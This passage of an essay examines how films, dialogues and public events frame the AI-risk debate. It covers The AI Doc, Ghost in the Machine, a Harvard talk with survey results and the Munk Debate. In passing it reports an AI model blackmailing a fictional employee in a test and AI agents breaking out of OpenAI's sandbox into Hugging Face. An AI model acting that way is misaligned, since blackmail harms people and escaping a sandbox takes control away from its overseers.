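Finally, a reader can skip the winner's speeches and see whether the opponent's part makes sense on its own. Trapaucius's part reads more like a comic monologue about iridium, but Cleanthes's makes sense because he argues for a position that many intelligent people held.

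| Work | Who supplied the opponent's words | Does the opponent's best argument appear? | Could a real opponent reply in it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo's *Dialogue* | Galileo | No, it omits Tycho's system | No |
| Hume's *Dialogues* | Hume, after asking a friend for help | Largely | No |
| Cegłowski's talk | Cegłowski, in a summary of Bostrom | In part | No |
| Ngo and Yudkowsky | Ngo | Ngo decided | Yes |
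| *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* | Davis | Largely, until the doorbell rings | No |
| "On Fleshling Safety" | Yudkowsky | No, it omits training on human writing | No |

No author can satisfy every opponent, because optimists about AI have no standard argument. Barnett and colleagues make the same complaint about the AI safety community. A line that one optimist accepts may therefore embarrass another, but an author can at least consult the people the dialogue is aimed at. Yudkowsky had particular effective altruists in mind, and he could have asked one of them to write Trapaucius's part.

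## How films and public events choose who counts as a side

Yudkowsky could write Trapaucius's lines, but a documentary director has to film people who speak for themselves. The director still chooses whom to invite, what to ask and how to order the answers, and the organiser of a public debate makes similar choices. Suppose a town holds a meeting about a bypass, and two speakers argue fiercely over whether to build it north or south of the river. Even though neither says anything unfair, a resident who thinks the town doesn't need a bypass hears nobody make that case.

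### Who speaks in *The AI Doc*

Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell had a far bigger subject to divide up in *The AI Doc*. Roher was about to become a father, and his worry about the child's future frames the film. Silverstein (2026) reports in *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* that the team held preliminary interviews with about 140 people and filmed more than 40. Film Festival Today's *SXSW Review* credits the word "apocaloptimist" to one of them, Jason Matheny, who heads the research organisation RAND. The word means someone who takes the dangers seriously and still has hope.

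The film earned only about $1.3 million in cinemas, but Netflix has since added it, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026).

In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) sort the interviews into roughly four groups. One of the interviewees is Emily Bender, the linguist who calls *AI 2027* fan fiction.

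| Group, in order | Some of the speakers | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimists | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Jeffrey Ladish, Connor Leahy, Ajeya Cotra | Why AI might kill everyone |
| Optimists | Peter Diamandis, Guillaume Verdon, Daniela Amodei, Reid Hoffman | Better healthcare, and past technologies that turned out well |
| Critics of the industry | Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Karen Hao | Deepfakes, inequality, water use, underpaid workers |
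| Company heads | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis | The race between their companies, and whether it will end well |

Some viewers didn't see the third group, the critics, as a distinct side. The Fox News reviewer describes a film in three parts, with alarmists, optimists and tech giants, while Screen Anarchy's reviewer counts two perspectives, with the directors somewhere in between. Both mention subjects the critics raise, such as deepfakes or the environmental cost of AI, but they treat these as topics and don't count the critics as a side in the argument.

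The film interviews a fair number of critics. In Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt sorts 18 interviewees into four camps: seven voices of alarm, five people who work on AI ethics, two boosters and four people who run AI companies. Her sorting is rough. She counts Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* among the doomers, while Pulliam-Moore (2026), in *The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece for doomers and accelerationists alike*, places him in the film's third part, as a whistleblower.

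How long people appear in a film matters more than how many appear. In *The AI Doc*, Gebru, a former Google researcher, connects the development of AI with a rise of "techno-fascism" in Silicon Valley, but Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* says she appears only briefly and never gets to develop the idea. Pulliam-Moore thinks the film's third part is its strongest but complains that it is rushed.

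### One question for everybody

Roher asks his interviewees whether they would have a child today. Fortune (2026) puts Yudkowsky, who advises against it, at the pessimistic end of the film's range of views and Diamandis at the optimistic end. Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei tells people to do what they would have done anyway. Altman says he isn't scared and is expecting a baby in March.

The question about children suits an audience that knows nothing about AI, because everyone understands the stakes and nobody can hide behind jargon. But it also places the speakers on a scale from dread to delight, which doesn't fit some speakers' views. TechRepublic's *New Sundance Film Examines AI Anxiety, Power, and the Future of Humanity* reports Bender's complaint that the usual way of talking about AI can "exclude and dehumanize the people it is already impacting". She could answer yes or no to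 the question about children without addressing that complaint.

A person who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy would probably tell Roher to have the baby. On screen, that person would sound like Diamandis, who gives the same advice because he expects AI to give people enormous new powers.

The question also asks how people feel, so nobody has to argue for an answer. Altman may be sincere, but TheWrap's *'The AI Doc' Review* (2026) objects that the film barely examines the huge financial interest he and the other company heads have in sounding calm. Roher had a practical reason to be gentle. In Toronto Life's *Sam Altman is extraordinarily good at acting human*, he says most of the company heads turned him down at first. He did get one very useful answer when he asked Altman for a promise instead of a feeling. When Roher asked whether he could assure him that everything would be fine,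 Altman said, "That is impossible."

### What the order does

In the film, Roher hears the pessimists, despairs, and goes looking for hope because his wife asks him to. Muldowney and Bender noticed that many clips in the third part come from interviews the audience has already seen. The order in which Roher appears to learn things is therefore partly a result of editing.

The order gives each group a different job. The pessimists explain a danger. Then, as Mowshowitz points out, Roher openly asks for a way to be optimistic, so the optimists have to comfort him rather than answer Yudkowsky. Most of them say that earlier technologies frightened people and turned out well. Mowshowitz concludes that there are no good arguments that we have nothing to worry about. But he also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who says that there are better arguments for thinking the risk is small and that nobody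 in the film made them. The optimists' poor showing in the film is weak evidence against optimism if the directors invited optimists who don't know its best arguments, or asked them for reassurance.

TheWrap's reviewer says that when each side gets a long turn without challenge, the order can become a problem. It's hard to say which side the order helps. In 1959, the psychologists Norman Miller and Donald Campbell had people read the two sides of a court case, and varied the gaps between the first side, the second side and the verdict. The first side had an advantage when people read both together and judged a week later. The second had an advantage when people read it a week after the first and judged at once. With no gaps, neither side gained much. Viewers of *The AI Doc* hear everyone within two hours, so the pessimists, who speak first, may gain a little if viewers make up their minds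 a week later, but the film is very different from a trial transcript.

Weiss-Blatt objects to the film presenting Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology as the middle ground between the doomers and the accelerationists. The film closes with his call to action and a code that viewers can scan. She points out that his centre received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute for work that included messaging on extinction risk. She also says Harris approached the producers about AI before they decided to make the film. This doesn't make him wrong, but he looks moderate mainly because the film places him between Yudkowsky and Diamandis, and he would look like an alarmist beside Bender and a few economists.

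Because Roher rarely interrupts, weak claims from every camp go unanswered:

- Ladish says an AI model that blackmailed a fictional employee learned to do so "on its own". Weiss-Blatt replies that researchers at Anthropic tried hundreds of prompts to get that result. Both can be right, since nobody needs to teach a model blackmail in order to build a situation that encourages it.
- One speaker says AI can make pictures "from scratch". Muldowney and Bender reply that these systems depend on vast collections of existing pictures.
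- Hao, a journalist, says data centres may leave people without drinking water. Weiss-Blatt answers that in Maricopa County, Arizona, they used 905 million gallons in a year while golf courses used 29 billion. That is about 3% as much as the golf courses, though a county total can't show whether one town's wells are running low.

### The premise that doomers and boosters share

Muldowney and Bender mainly criticize *The AI Doc* as "hype of the doomer-booster variety". Doomers and boosters both expect companies to get immensely powerful AI if they keep adding computing power and training data. Muldowney and Bender call this AI "imaginary tech", and viewers trying to decide whether it will ruin us or save us may never ask whether it will exist at all.

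Bender and Alex Hanna had made the same charge before the film, telling KQED that boosters and doomers are flip sides of the same coin. After a screening in May, panellists at Dartmouth College agreed that the film amplifies hype and anxiety that bring AI companies investment and contracts, according to Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026). The panel didn't offer any evidence about investors.

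The rest of the charge doesn't depend on who profits. But every debate takes something for granted, and people who argue about the retirement age don't have to prove first that pensions should exist. A shared premise is a problem when informed people dispute it and the audience can't tell that they do. Informed people do dispute whether superintelligence will arrive, and how soon. Viewers of *The AI Doc* get some sign of this, since Bender is in the film and, as Engadget reads it, Roher says that artificial general intelligence isn't inevitable. However, most of her camp's screen time goes to present harms, so a viewer could easily conclude that Bender worries about both deepfakes and superintelligence, when she thinks superintelligence is make-believe.

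Weiss-Blatt makes almost the opposite complaint, that the film favours the doomers. She accuses it of false balance for putting the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li beside Yudkowsky, whom she introduces as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. Her example leaves out Yoshua Bengio, who also appears in the film, has won computer science's highest award and shares many of Yudkowsky's fears.

Mowshowitz notes with some amusement that people who call the film propaganda can't agree on what it is propaganda for. Their disagreement doesn't show that the film is fair, because Roher could have favoured the doomers over the boosters and also given too little room to people who reject both.

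### *Ghost in the Machine*

Bender also appears in Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*, a documentary she likes much better. It premiered at the same Sundance festival as *The AI Doc*, and Bender attended (photo caption in Adams, 2026, *“Ghost in the Machine” Is a Documentary*). Both directors started with a program that makes images or video. Roher was frightened and impressed by what his produced. Veatch was horrified by the racist and sexist results she saw while testing OpenAI's video generator with other artists, and again when the company showed little interest.

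According to Muldowney and Bender, Veatch then followed footnotes and interviewed about three dozen experts in many fields. Her 110-minute film traces AI back through statistics to eugenics, the movement to breed "better" human beings, and covers environmental damage and badly paid work. It deliberately leaves out the heads of the AI companies. "I wouldn't trust a story that featured their voices," Veatch said in an interview quoted in Bui's *Could AI Make This Documentary?*

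Veatch also decided who counts as a side. She made an essay with a thesis and didn't present it as a debate, which is more open about what the audience is getting. But a viewer who sees only her film won't hear the case for taking superintelligence seriously from anyone who believes it. The origins of AI tell us little about how powerful it will become, just as some founders of modern statistics were eugenicists and their methods still work. Bui, who is sceptical of AI, expects fellow sceptics to leave either film with much the same views as before.

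Muldowney and Bender praise Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine* for leaving viewers better informed. Bender appears in the film and agrees with it, so she is not a neutral judge of it, just as Yudkowsky would not be of Roher's film.

### A developed third position

*AI Risks*, a 2023 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, describes three factions. "Doomsayers" fear extinction, "reformers" want to deal with present harms such as racist policing tools, and "warriors" talk about national security and competition with China. A programme with one doomsayer and one booster leaves out the reformers and the warriors, who also disagree with each other.

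Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the fullest alternative to the shared premise in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology." They consider AI important, but "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are. Those technologies changed nearly everything, but they took decades and never escaped human control.

They separate steps that forecasts often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and then people and organisations change how they work. Each step can only go so fast, and the last is usually the slowest. Factory owners had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because they first had to redesign their buildings. A hospital may have a model that reads scans perfectly and still need years of trials, insurance and training before it relies on it.

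Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence alone gives a machine power over people, because people will have AI tools of their own. So they prefer measures that help society withstand accidents and misuse, and they oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted groups because that could concentrate power. Boosters might dislike their slow timetable, and Yudkowsky would say the plan fails as soon as a machine is smarter than all the people meant to withstand it.

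In November 2025, they published a statement with Kokotajlo and other *AI 2027* co-authors about what they agreed on. Both groups accepted that AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds strong general AI, and that such a system wouldn't be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI shouldn't control critical systems. So the two sides can say exactly what they disagree about, which is whether strong general AI is likely to come soon. *The AI Doc* would have been clearer if Roher had asked Kokotajlo and Narayanan that question together.

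### Replies to the charge

Defenders of the film point out that people on both sides called it fair. Mowshowitz lists Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who highly recommended it, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading accelerationist who posts as Beff Jezos and found it pretty balanced in the end. That is good evidence that Roher didn't distort what either camp believes, but it hardly answers Muldowney and Bender. They say the film suits both camps, just as the northerner and the southerner would both approve of the bypass meeting.

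A better reply is that the quarrel matters for policy. Yudkowsky wants governments to ban superintelligence and Verdon wants to speed AI up, so a government can't satisfy both. Tyrell's position doesn't fit either side very well, since he told Bui that he believes in the technology but not in the tech companies. Harris told Democracy Now! in October 2026 that the race would change once people feared everyone losing more than they feared losing to a rival. A company that wanted free advertising would be unlikely to choose that message, even if it gains something from sounding powerful.

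The shared premise may also be true. Muldowney and Bender wrote in January 2026, six months before AI agents broke out of OpenAI's sandbox and into Hugging Face. Nate Soares and the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin mention AI systems good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters expected. Such results make it risky to call AI that can do hard intellectual work "imaginary". They don't show that companies will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption also still holds up fairly well, because it never depended on models being stupid.

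If very powerful AI is close, a film is right to focus on the argument over whether it will kill us. Viewers would still need to know that some experts think such AI isn't close, because otherwise they can't tell which evidence should change their minds.

### An evening at Harvard

A live event can be easier to study than a film, because the organisers have the audience in one room before and after. Kestin and Soares surveyed people at a book talk at Harvard on 11 March for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety, and the audience had the last 13 minutes.

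One of Kestin's objections was that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values better than other kinds of AI would. Yudkowsky's alien dialogue leaves out this argument, so the Harvard audience heard a stronger case for optimism than Trapaucius makes.

About 180 people came, and 89 of them could be matched across both surveys. Each chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Using the midpoint of each range, Kestin and Soares found that the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

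| Familiarity with the topic | People | Raised estimate | Didn't change | Lowered estimate | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

Newcomers changed their views the most, which fits the finding that people who know little about a subject are easier to persuade. The fall among experts comes from two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections, but admit that the group is too small to support strong conclusions.

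The paper also reports that the median rose from 50% to 70%, which sounds much larger than six points, though most people didn't change their answer. The median can jump by a whole range when a few people near the middle move up. A change from 59% to 61% would also count as a 20-point rise, because the two figures fall in different ranges.

Kestin and Soares also report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1. Of the 35 people who changed their estimate, 29 raised it and six lowered it. The ratio compares a hypothesis fitted to those results, with a 29 in 35 chance of moving up, to one in which up and down are equally likely. It makes the upward drift very hard to attribute to luck, but it doesn't show what caused it, and the study had no control group to help identify the cause. People might have raised their estimates after any hour spent thinking about extinction, or because they had just sat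 among a sympathetic crowd.

Kestin and Soares take the accompanying rise in confidence as a sign that people really changed their beliefs, but an audience swayed by a good speaker would also feel more confident.

Soares was the only advocate, the talk was about his book, and he co-authored the study, so one person with a strong interest in the result helped choose both the treatment and the measurement. That doesn't mean he reported anything falsely, and the paper discloses the single speaker and possible social pressure. The audience had also chosen to come. Its average estimate before the talk was 50.5%, against 16.2% for AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey. If some of them left because they were unconvinced, results from the matched group would overstate how persuasive the talk was.

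Kestin and Soares call the conversation "two-sided", and it was in the sense that persuasion researchers use, because Soares had to answer objections. Kestin could choose hard objections, but it wasn't his job to defend a rival view against Soares's replies.

### The Munk Debate

At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, the opponents spoke for themselves. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. The audience voted before and after the debate, and support for the motion fell from 67% to 64%. Under the Munk rules, the side that gains votes wins, so LeCun and Mitchell won even though most of the audience still disagreed with them.

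The opposing side held a wider range of views than either side of a panel that pits doomers against boosters. LeCun expected machines to surpass people eventually but thought engineers could keep the machines obedient. Mitchell doubted that machines were close to surpassing people. Both argued against the motion, so the audience couldn't vote for one of these reasons and against the other. The motion was also vague, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 3% could call that a threat or not.

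A three-point fall could happen without any persuasion. If one voter in ten switched sides at random, the motion would lose 6.7 of its 67 points and gain 3.3 from the other side, leaving it with 63.6%, or 64% after rounding. The larger side loses more voters because it starts with more. The vote totals can't show whether this happened or LeCun performed well.

The results can't show that Soares gained ground because he had no opponent, or that Bengio and Tegmark lost ground because they had two. The Harvard survey measured estimates of probability, while the Munk vote counted people for and against. Everyone in Toronto could have raised their estimate of the risk by six points without changing their vote. The speakers, the cities and people's reasons for coming also differed. By the Harvard talk, the audience had lived with systems like ChatGPT for more than three years, whereas ChatGPT was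 seven months old at the time of the Munk Debate.

### Testing the format

To isolate the effect of the format, researchers would have to keep the advocate and the arguments the same and assign people to events at random. They could recruit newcomers, since experts hardly moved at Harvard, and give each person an hour of one of these:

- Soares speaks alone.
- Soares answers a moderator's objections.
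- Soares debates a booster, whom other boosters have chosen.
- Soares debates someone who rejects the shared premise, whom other sceptics have chosen.
- An expert talks about something unrelated, such as volcanoes.

Participants would answer the same questions before the event, straight afterwards and a month later. Researchers should ask how likely they think catastrophe is, and how likely they think superintelligence is within ten years. If Muldowney and Bender are right, people who watch a doomer debate a booster will become more confident that superintelligence is coming, whichever speaker they prefer, while those who watch the sceptic will show a smaller increase or none. Researchers could also ask participants to describe the main positions among experts and count how many mention one that no speaker held.

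The experiment would need far more than 89 people. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, researchers need roughly 225 people per format, or 1,125 for all five, to have a good chance of detecting a four-point difference between two formats. Using recorded events would make that affordable. Roher and Tyrell could run a cheaper test by recutting *The AI Doc* with the optimists first, or with Bender first, and showing each version to a different audience.
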